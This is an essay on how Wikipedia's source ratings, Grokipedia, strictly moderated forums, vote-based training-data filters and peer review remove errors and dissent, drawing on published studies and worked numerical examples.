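Critics including Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and wrote its neutrality policy, say its source ratings shut out conservative outlets. In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, Sanger calls Wikipedia's idea of consensus an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, has called the ratings a blacklist.

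Defenders reply that editors rate sources on accuracy. They can point out that editors have also deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and that *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, which both have conservative opinion pages, are rated generally reliable. *National Review*, a conservative magazine, has the same middle rating as the left-leaning *Salon*.

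Counting the excluded outlets on each side can't show whether Wikipedia's list is politically biased. A fair test of accuracy will exclude more right-wing outlets if more of them publish false stories. The list could also name some left-wing outlets and still be unfair, if editors forgive errors by outlets they agree with. A better test would compare how the list treats outlets with the same error rate but different politics, using fact-checks by people who don't know which outlet published each story. Nobody seems to have done this for the whole list.

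The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of Fox News. In 2010 editors decided that the network was politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, citing the network's coverage of Covid-19 and climate change and its false reports of "no-go zones" in British cities. By 2024 they considered it generally unreliable on those subjects, though not on others. The editors pointed to specific errors, which supports the defenders, but critics could fairly ask whether they examined the mistakes of liberal networks as closely.

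The history of the *Daily Mail* vote gives the critics a stronger argument. If a ban failed while certain editors were present and passed after they left, the result depended partly on who was voting, so a source's rating doesn't measure accuracy alone. The decision may still have been right, since the editors who left may have been defending a bad source.

### An encyclopedia with looser sourcing

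In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares 883,858 Grokipedia articles, collected within days of the launch, with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to the foundation that runs Wikipedia.

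Grokipedia labeled 56% of the articles as adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. The rest differed more, particularly on controversial subjects.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sources that outside raters score at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
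| Articles citing at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Controversial articles citing at least one source that outside raters score 0.2 or lower | 1.9% | 6.4% |

Grokipedia's sources rate worse than Wikipedia's both on Wikipedia's own list and on the outside scores, which combine several expert ratings of news sites. This suggests that the list reflects more than one community's taste. But the outside raters may share the Wikipedia editors' politics, and neither set of ratings covers most of the citations.

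Grokipedia cites almost twice as many sources as Wikipedia, so its lower percentage of reliable sources doesn't mean it cites fewer of them. Its articles contain roughly 1.2 times as many citations to generally reliable sources as Wikipedia's, and 3.7 times as many to generally unreliable ones. It also cites more academic websites. The added sources include right-wing American and Indian outlets, Chinese and Iranian state media, and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Looser sourcing brought in more points of view and more unreliable material.

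Some of the new material doesn't express a point of view. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with the Grok chatbot. One of these conversations, cited in support of a sentence about former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to dig up dirt on him.

Looser sourcing also didn't produce neutral articles. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities.

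In February 2026, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average lean hardly changed. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the researchers fitted a line to the November data:

shift in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The ideology score comes from votes in Congress and is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 leans 0.18 further right on Grokipedia, while that of a liberal with a score of −0.5 leans 0.05 further left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so the biographies of moderate Democrats move slightly to the right.

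Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Grokipedia might then contain a wider range of political voices than Wikipedia, but fewer within each article. Republicans' biographies gained sentences classified as conservative and almost none classified as liberal. However, the classifier can't distinguish supporting a position from describing it, so part of the difference may come from Grokipedia including more about each politician's beliefs.

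For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie asked four language models to rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased for or against their subject, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though the gap was small in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia favoured those from socially liberal ones.

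The models' neutrality ratings varied widely. DeepSeek's model rated 87% of all the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, but leaving the definition out of the instructions changed few of the ratings in a test on 100 pairs of articles. However, language models learn from Wikipedia, so they may have picked up its tone as their standard for neutral writing.

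These comparisons can't isolate the effect of sourcing rules, because Grokipedia also replaced a crowd of editors with one model. The two sites' contributors seem to differ as well. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) used editing records to estimate what kind of contributor each article attracts, and found only a weak correlation between the sites (0.18). The Grokipedia data came from a short period soon after the site began accepting edits. It is unknown whether any of its contributors are former Wikipedia editors.

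### From Wikipedia's rules to quality filters

Wikipedia's sourcing rules can affect language models directly, because developers train on its articles, often several times. If editors remove a view for lack of reliable sources, a model won't learn that view from Wikipedia, although it may still learn it from other web pages.

Wikipedia's sourcing decisions can also affect training data through quality filters. Some classifiers use Wikipedia's articles as their reference corpus, and at least one uses the pages that Wikipedia cites. When editors deprecate an outlet and delete its citations, its pages disappear from the second kind of corpus. The share of articles citing deprecated or blacklisted sources fell by a factor of 5.6. If an outlet's pages became rarer in the reference corpus by the same factor, an ideal classifier would lower the score of one of its pages from 0.5 to 0.15. A strict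 cut-off would then remove that page from the training text, even though editors had only decided not to cite the outlet.

Real classifiers would apply such a decision imprecisely. Wikipedia's editors can look up an outlet's record of corrections, reject the outlet on politics but accept it on sport, and reverse a rating after an argument. Most quality filters use only the text of a page. A filter trained on Wikipedia's citations might learn to penalize tabloid headlines and chatty prose, and so reject accurate local papers that write in the same style. Because a made-up quote looks like a real one, the filter wouldn't learn why editors distrusted the *Daily Mail*.

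Grokipedia could show this difference. Wikipedia's editors rated it an unreliable source in early 2026, but a filter that uses Wikipedia as its reference corpus would probably score its articles highly, because they read like encyclopedia articles and more than half of those at launch were adapted from Wikipedia.

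## What do strictly moderated expert forums gain and lose?

Wikipedia's editors revise one shared article, but on a question-and-answer forum each person writes a separate answer, and moderators decide which answers stay. Forum moderation is closer to quality filtering than Wikipedia editing is, because a moderator usually keeps or removes a whole answer. Researchers have counted removals and run experiments on participation and voting, but nobody seems to have measured whether strict moderation makes answers more accurate or how often it removes a defensible minority view.

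### Three sets of rules

AskHistorians is a community on the discussion site Reddit where anyone can ask about events at least 20 years old. Answers must be original, detailed and comprehensive, and moderators remove jokes, anecdotes and speculation. Gilbert (2020), who interviewed moderators and users for *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, reports that writers have to give sources only if someone asks, though many include them anyway. In 2017, about 35 volunteers moderated the forum, many of them experts in some field of history. If they remove an answer, its writer can ask why and get advice on improving it. According to the American Historical Association, moderators award the label of expert based on the quality of three answers, so people without academic qualifications can earn it too.

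Physics Stack Exchange excludes theories outside mainstream physics. Its policy, *Is non-mainstream physics allowed here?*, defines mainstream physics as what a significant portion of physicists accept, and a modern theory doesn't qualify until a reputable journal has published it. Users can vote to close questions based on other theories, and they can flag such answers for moderators to delete. But a wrong answer that claims to work within a mainstream theory stays up, and readers are supposed to vote it down and explain the mistake. The policy would therefore exclude even a correct modern theory if no reputable journal had published it.

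An excluded theorist can use the site's chat room, or publish the theory in a journal first, which leaves the decision to the referees. One user complained that the site would have closed Einstein's posts in 1905. Another replied that the site isn't a place to publish theories. The policy may also keep out some refutations. When a user asked whether people could post questions such as why cold fusion can't work, a moderator thought not, but wasn't sure. Although AskHistorians bans Holocaust denial, its moderators answer sincere questions about deniers' claims with a prepared rebuttal.

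Physics Forums twice tried to give dissenters a section of their own. According to its *Policy on Speculative Discussions*, the staff closed the first in 2005 because arguments with cranks took up too much time. The second required an opening post like the abstract of a journal article. Very few posts met that standard, and those that did attracted little discussion or turned into one person's blog. The staff closed that section in 2011. This is the staff's own account and gives no counts, but it suggests that giving dissenters space doesn't help much if nobody wants to read them.

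The third forum, r/science, is a Reddit community that discusses new research. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, lists the forum's rules. Anyone who dismisses an established finding must provide evidence, and critics must assume that the researchers have basic competence. The list has no matching requirement for people who accept a finding. Moderators also remove personal anecdotes from non-professionals, so the café owner couldn't describe her payroll there, though she could cite a study of small cafés.

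### What removal rates hide

In 2017 an AskHistorians question about old photographs of women performing a sex show for soldiers became very popular. Only 39 of its 723 comments remained, but few of the comments were attempts at an answer. One moderator counted 594 comments, of which 534 were questions or complaints about the removals and most of the other 60 were one-liners. He called it the worst thread he had seen for such complaints, so these proportions aren't typical.

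Some of the removed comments offered another interpretation. A moderator had written the main answer, which stressed how little power the women had compared with the soldiers. One removed comment suggested that the women might have done it for money. Other users questioned whether consent was an issue and got replies, and one changed their mind, so some of the dispute remained. But a moderator was arguing one side while his colleagues decided which replies would stay.

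Strict removal doesn't seem to leave popular questions unanswered. A moderator checked the top 50 posts of each month over two years and found that 96% got a response. In a 2016 census with 3,893 responses, 91.6% of users thought the moderation was about right. However, people who disliked it had probably left, and readers can trust a wrong answer. A better test would have historians grade kept and removed answers without knowing which were which. This would be feasible because the moderators gave Gilbert the complete log of the photographs thread, including the removed comments.

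Many of the gaps on AskHistorians come from who asks and votes. In the census, 81% of users were men, and moderators said that questions about war and weapons were common while questions about women's lives were rare. A former moderator tried to recruit experts on African history but had little success, which he put down to the small number of questions and votes. One African user wrote that they could answer some questions but chose not to because people worded them so negatively, so there were no answers for moderators to remove.

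### Newcomers

Strict rules might also discourage people from commenting. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. In the month before the experiment, the moderators removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments. For 29 days, software posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions, and the moderators didn't know which.

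In 2,190 discussions of journal articles, posting the rules increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average and made each comment 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. If moderators would have removed 52 of 100 newcomers' comments without the posted rules, they would remove about 75 of 170 with them, and the number left up would rise from 48 to about 95.

An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) also covered 24 question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists, where the effect was the opposite. The table uses figures from this analysis, in which newcomers' comments on articles rose by 59%.

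| Change when the rules were posted | Discussions of articles | Sessions with scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' comments | +59% | −65.5% |
| All comments | +57% | −54% |
| Comments removed | +36% | −29% |

Matias hadn't planned this comparison, and 24 sessions is a small sample. The message in those sessions was also longer and told academics how to get a label showing their expertise, which may have made other people feel unwelcome.

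The experiment tested the effect of announcing strict rules, not of having them, because moderators enforced the same rules in every discussion. It also didn't record the newcomers' opinions. Posting the rules could bring in more people while putting off those who disagree with most of the forum.

### Quality or opinion?

Moderators may remove comments because they disagree with them. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) studied removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users and found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own politics. In matched comparisons, having a comment removed discouraged people from later political speech in the same community. In a simulation, biased removal intensified echo chambers.

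The data came from more than a hundred local communities. Reddit leans left on average, but Huang told Godfrey (2024) in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* that the bias was "not limited to any one side". These weren't expert forums, and moderators who have to judge depth and sources may have less room for bias, though they still have to decide what counts as "established" or "in-depth".

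A difference in removal rates isn't always a sign of bias, because people who expect a hostile audience may write more rudely. Even neutral moderators can end up with fewer minority opinions, as Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, show with a mathematical model. How much a reader likes a post is

liking = −α·D − (1 − α)·T + ε

where D is 1 if the author is on the other political side and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the post is toxic and 0 otherwise, and ε is random. A higher α means that readers mind opposing views more and toxicity less.

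Suppose 80% of users are on one side, and moderators remove toxic posts from both sides equally. The remaining posts then get more readers. If a polite post gains 100 readers at random, about 80 of them will be allies if its author is in the majority, but only about 20 if its author is in the minority. When α is high and one side is much larger, authors in the majority write more and those in the minority write less. A historian with an unpopular but well-sourced interpretation might stop answering for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

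The closest experiment found no such effect from a mild form of moderation. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities for four weeks. In two of them, the researchers reminded people to stay civil and turned on Reddit's built-in spam filter and other controls. This didn't make participation more equal or reduce toxicity. Paying people $2 for each day they commented did make participation more equal. But the members of each community held fairly similar opinions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with minority opinions, and comments were rarely toxic to begin with.

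Moderators may also remove criticism of themselves. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that in 16% of the Reddit communities it examined, moderators had removed more than 90% of comments containing the word "mod". According to *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), the average community removes 102 posts or comments that don't mention the moderators for every one that does. These findings are compatible, because comments that mention moderators can be a tiny share of removals even in a community that removes nearly all of them. For example, if 11 comments mention the moderators and 10 of them are removed along with 1,020 others, the removal rate for such comments is 91% and the ratio is still 102 to 1.

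### Voting

Votes change which answers people see without deleting any of them. Moderators at AskHistorians distrust votes because most voters can't judge the history, vote by their own biases, and favour early answers. One expert recalled mediocre answers that had 30 or 40 votes by the time he arrived, while only 8 or 10 people saw his own. On r/science, Kaiser, Fähnrich and Heintz analysed 694,147 posts and found that voting directed attention towards particular sources and topics.

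Early votes also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor took 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site and gave some of them a random upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. An upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Because the upvotes were random, comment quality doesn't explain this increase. Other readers' votes offset the random downvotes. The upvotes had a clear effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on every subject.

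Seeing what others think can also narrow a group's opinions without making them more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density, five times in a row. Students who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's average error didn't fall significantly. In a model, these changes would be described as less spread and worse calibration.

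Later work found that the outcome depends on who influences whom. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola showed people a few others' estimates and let them revise their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate even as opinions converged, because people with better first estimates changed them less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was right. A forum that puts the top-voted answer first looks more like the network with one person at the centre.

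Votes may also affect who keeps writing. In the experiment with six communities, Oswald and colleagues found that people whose earlier comments had received more upvotes went on to comment more. This was a correlation, so the upvotes may not have caused the extra comments. If they did, popular opinions would gain more comments as well as a better position on the page.

### From forum votes to training text

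*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced WebText, the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. WebText contains millions of pages that were linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). In the notes to its *gpt-2* code, OpenAI describes this cut-off as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". Because a Reddit post starts with a score of 1, two more upvotes were enough.

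Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, the open replica, or about 3,100 domains, supply 75% of its documents. The BBC and *The Guardian* are the largest, with 1.5% each. The *Daily Mail* is ninth, with 0.77%, though Wikipedia's editors had deprecated it, so two human systems for choosing good sources gave opposite results for the same newspaper.

Votes may not have caused all of this concentration, since large sites publish more pages and a blogging platform with thousands of authors counts as one domain. But the voters weren't typical of the public. In 2016, 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative.

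These votes also affect pages that nobody on Reddit linked to. GPT-3's filter used WebText as part of its reference corpus, and the filter for *The Pile* used only OpenWebText2, another replica of WebText. To pass such a filter, a page has to resemble those that Reddit users voted for.

Li and colleagues trained the DataComp-LM filter directly on forum answers. Half of its roughly 400,000 training documents were examples of good text, drawn from AI-written instructions and answers and from popular posts on ExplainLikeImFive, Reddit's forum for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) specifies that the posts were question threads combined with their top-scoring answers. The forum's voters choose among explanations written for beginners and don't need any expertise.

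It isn't clear how much the votes helped. When Li and colleagues used OpenWebText2 alone as the reference corpus, the model scored 34.7, the lowest score among the four corpora they compared. The mixture with ExplainLikeImFive did best, but that may be because of the AI-written examples.

A classifier trained on popular answers also doesn't score pages as the voters would. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a filter built in the same way and found that it gave many well-written, informative texts a 0% probability of being high quality, and many nonsensical ones 100%. The paper attributes the low scores to the negative examples, which were ordinary web pages and included plenty of good writing. Other developers have still reused the original classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025), for instance, combines it with a second one trained partly on a language model's ratings of educational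 value.

Moderators' decisions can also affect training data directly. For the Reddit portion of Dolma, the corpus behind the early Olmo models, developers dropped everything moderators had removed, along with comments that had fewer than 3 votes or fewer than 500 characters (*Dolma*, 2024). Reddit users can still scroll down to an unpopular comment, but the vote cut-off removes it from the corpus. If moderators kept comments expressing a minority view at 0.9 times the majority's rate, and the remaining ones reached three votes at 0.7 times the majority's rate, the minority view's share of comments would fall from 30% to 21% before any quality classifier was applied.

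## Does peer review reject dissent along with error?

In peer review, specialists judge a piece of work before it is published. A researcher sends a manuscript to a journal, and an editor either rejects it straight away (a desk rejection) or sends it to a few researchers in the same field. These referees report on its strengths and faults, and the editor makes the final decision. Funding agencies use similar reviews to choose among grant proposals for research that has not been done yet.

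Complaints about peer review often mix up error, dissent and novelty. An error is a mistake in method, reasoning or fact. A dissenting paper contradicts the prevailing view in its field, and a novel one contains ideas, or combinations of ideas, that earlier work didn't. A paper that repeats a famous experiment and fails to find the original effect is dissenting but not novel. A paper that introduces a technique for measuring a hormone is novel even if its results agree with earlier ones. Either paper could contain errors.

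### How many errors referees catch

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three test papers and sent them to 607 referees for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. On average, the referees found about 30% of the major errors (2.58 of the nine in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third), and training them made little difference.

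The referees most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding errors was therefore associated with recommending rejection, but many referees missed a fault serious enough to undermine the whole trial.

An earlier experiment gave similar results. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no referee found more than five, according to the review *The Peer Review Process*. These counts probably understate what referees could find, because someone who has decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of those referees recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. But referees also miss faults in real papers. *Four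 Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Several referees should catch more errors than one. If each has a 30% chance of finding a given error, and their chances are independent, all three will miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), so at least one will find it 66% of the time. But if 30% of errors are obvious to everyone and the rest are invisible to everyone, three referees will find no more than one would. The real figure is probably between 30% and 66%, since some errors are easier to spot than others.

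Peer review seems to affect accuracy more by rejecting papers than by correcting them. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, cite several studies which found that the core content of manuscripts changes little between submission and publication. Most of the changes were to framing, tone and formatting. A change of tone could still improve calibration if a referee persuades an author to write "may" instead of "does".

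Referees' overall opinions still contain useful information. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes David Card and Stefano DellaVigna's study of leading economics journals. Even among papers the journals rejected, those with better reviews got more citations. But citations measure attention rather than truth, and later readers may share the referees' preferences.

### Results that referees don't want to see

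In the classic experiment on dissent, *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) recruited 75 referees from a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, which uses rewards to change behaviour. Critics argued that rewards could backfire, because a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles might lose interest once the prizes stop. He wrote up a fictitious experiment on this question and gave every referee the same introduction and methods.

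Some referees read that rewards had worked as behaviourists expected. For others, Mahoney swapped the rewarded children's results with those of a comparison group, which reversed the conclusion. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that supported behaviourism for one group and criticised it for the other. He received 67 reviews, and the table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

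| Results in the manuscript | Rating of the methods | Recommendation to publish | Referees who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed, with a supportive discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed, with a critical discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The last column concerns an accidental error in Mahoney's manuscript, which described dividing eight children into groups of three. Referees who disagreed with the results were nearly three times as likely to notice the error as those who agreed with them.

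Uneven checking doesn't necessarily remove much dissent. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers are dissenting, and a fifth of the papers on each side contain a serious error. If referees notice these errors at the rates Mahoney found, and the journal rejects only the papers in which they notice one, it will publish 171 dissenting papers and 760 others. The dissenting share falls only from 20% to 18.4%, and serious errors remain in 6.7% of the published dissenting papers, compared with 15.8% of the others. But Mahoney's referees also gave the same methods lower marks when they disliked the results. If the journal rejected half of the remaining dissenting papers for that reason, the dissenting share would fall to about 10%.

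On a settled question, referees have good reason to check the methods more carefully when a result contradicts a lot of earlier evidence, because such a result is more likely to come from a mistake. But psychologists were still arguing about rewards in 1977, so the referees had less reason to trust their own side. The impossible group sizes were also just as wrong in the manuscripts they liked.

The low marks for mixed results may be worse for a reader who wants to know how contested a question is. Studies of a contested question often give mixed results, and if referees reject those papers, the published literature will look more decisive than the evidence is. Referees who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw results they liked, so journals might reduce both problems by judging a study's methods before anyone knows what it found.

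Mahoney's groups were small, with 12 to 14 reviews in each, and he inferred the referees' views from the journal they worked for. A larger experiment, described in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), tested a related bias. In it, 210 referees for two orthopaedics journals each reviewed one of two versions of a trial, which found either a difference between treatments or no difference. The referees were more likely to recommend the version that found a difference, gave its methods higher scores and detected fewer errors in it. This shows a preference for positive findings, which isn't quite the same as a preference for findings the referee already believes, because a trial that finds no difference may not contradict anyone's views.

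The bias may also be smaller than these experiments suggest. Discover magazine describes a later experiment with dummy submissions, in which the researchers registered their plans in advance. It found a smaller effect than earlier studies with similar designs generally had.

### Novel proposals

There is more research on novelty, but the results conflict. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school offering grants for research on hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

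A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and other features, they estimated that the most novel proposals would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score.

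The researchers couldn't vary how novel a proposal was, so the random assignment doesn't make this a randomised test of novelty. Without the adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments reveal the true effect, but the analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, from roughly 50 proposals, which is a small sample for so many adjustments. They also can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

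Because evaluators were assigned at random, the study could test how their expertise affects the score. They scored proposals close to their own research about one point lower than proposals far from it, which goes against the idea that experts simply favour their own field. Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher because they see more of a proposal's faults.

### Novel papers

Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite result for journals. They analysed 27,323 papers submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and measured novelty by how unusual it was for a paper to cite particular journals together. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they calculated

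z = (observed pairings − expected pairings) / standard deviation of expected pairings

where the expected number comes from shuffling citations at random. A low z means that few papers cite both journals. They based a paper's novelty on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality on its typical ones.

Journals accepted 32% of these papers on average. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, after adjusting for other features. It was also 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. A paper can be both novel and conventional if it cites mostly familiar combinations of journals and a few surprising ones, and such papers generally did best.

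The referees showed no strong preference for or against novelty, so the preference for novel papers came mostly from editors. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors favoured the most novel papers over the least novel by 18.1 percentage points in their final decisions, even when the referees had been equally enthusiastic about both.

The best-known evidence that journals reject important work also involves many rejections by editors. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The journals rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most, and editors turned down 12 of those without consulting referees.

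This result suggests that editors are poor at spotting the biggest successes, but not that they are prejudiced against them. The three journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published. If acceptance had nothing to do with later citations, they would have accepted about one of the 14 most cited papers on average, and there would be a one in three chance that they accepted none. Highly cited papers also aren't necessarily novel or dissenting.

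Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, points out that rejecting a paper because it won't interest a journal's readers is different from finding it unsound. As the *BMJ*'s executive editor, Bloom had a stake in the argument, but newer data also show that much of the selection happens before peer review. The University of Vermont describes an analysis of more than 110,000 papers submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances* without sending them to referees.

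The two journals accepted 11.6% of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those from the least prestigious. As with the audits of quality filters, this gap between groups of writers doesn't show that some views were favored over others. The researchers also couldn't judge the papers' quality, so they don't know how much of the gap comes from bias. They expect the large volume of AI-written junk science to strain peer review further. Editors with less time for each manuscript might rely more on an author's reputation, which would make it harder for unknown dissenters to have their work considered.

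### Why the findings on novelty differ

Novelty may count against a grant proposal and in favour of a finished paper because only the paper has results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which fair-minded referees behave in just this way. A simple version uses Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the results are if the claim is true than if it is false. If a referee gives a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9) and the paper's evidence has a strength of 20, the odds rise to 20 to 9, or a 69% chance. The same evidence for a claim the referee already thought 90% likely raises its probability only to 99%. An editor who wants papers to change readers' minds will prefer the surprising one. But a grant panel has no results yet, so it has to choose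 between a claim with a 10% chance of being true and one with a 90% chance.

This also shows how a dissenting paper could be rejected without bias. If the referee starts by giving the claim a 1% chance of being true, the same evidence raises it to only 17%, and the referee will probably still think the paper is wrong. That caution prevents many errors on settled questions, but on contested ones the outcome depends on which side the referee already favors.

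The studies also define novelty differently. A proposal that combines two medical keywords for the first time while citing the usual journals would count as novel for Boudreau and colleagues but not for Teplitskiy and colleagues. Neither definition measures whether the work disagrees with anyone. Mahoney's result and the one from 49 journals could therefore both be correct, if journals favor new methods and topics but reject papers that contradict their referees.

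Missing papers could also explain part of the difference. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to leave out rejected papers that they couldn't find in print, including about half of those that *Cell* rejected. Suppose a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel papers and 20 of 100 conventional ones. If 30 of the rejected novel papers and 50 of the rejected conventional ones later appear elsewhere, the apparent acceptance rates are 40% (20 of 50) and 29% (20 of 70), so the journal would seem to favour novelty when it doesn't. The team found that novelty still predicted acceptance when they measured it from the original manuscripts of 2,778 *Cell* submissions, but that sample also included only papers they had found in print.

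Some papers never reach a journal. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied small fields of biomedical research after the early deaths of 452 leading scientists, comparing them with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase came mostly from people who hadn't been active in the field before. Among papers in the top 1% for citations, the increase was about 38%.

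The leading scientists don't seem to have excluded outsiders by rejecting their work. Only three of the 452 scientists sat on US National Institutes of Health grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. However, outsiders seemed to remain scarcer where the scientist's collaborators held influential positions, so gatekeeping may have played some part.

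The newcomers brought in new ideas and cited different earlier work, but their papers didn't generally overturn what the field believed. The study therefore shows that a prominent person can discourage novelty, but it is weaker evidence that they can discourage dissent. It also shows why acceptance rates can be misleading, since a field could accept every dissenting paper it receives and still publish very few if most people who disagree never write one.

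### A second chance elsewhere

A paper that one journal rejects usually appears in another, so the scientific literature as a whole loses far fewer papers than individual journals reject. In the study by Siler and colleagues, 80% of the rejected manuscripts were later published elsewhere. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) found in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* that 243 of the 331 papers their journal rejected (73%) were published elsewhere.

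This works because journals make partly independent decisions. If each journal accepts a fraction a of what it receives, and decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least one of n journals accepts a paper is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If five journals each have a 25% chance of accepting a paper, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 76%. If all five applied the same standard, the chance would still be 25%. Disagreement between referees, which authors often complain about, can therefore help an unpopular paper. Mahoney's referees expected their recommendations to agree closely (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the actual figure was 0.30.

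A paper that is rejected and then published elsewhere may reach fewer readers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, papers that a social simulation journal rejected and another journal published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for papers the first journal accepted. The referees may have been right about these papers, or readers may pay less attention to unfashionable work. Either way, readers can still find the papers.

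When a grant proposal is rejected, there may never be a paper for another journal to publish. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research they belonged to.

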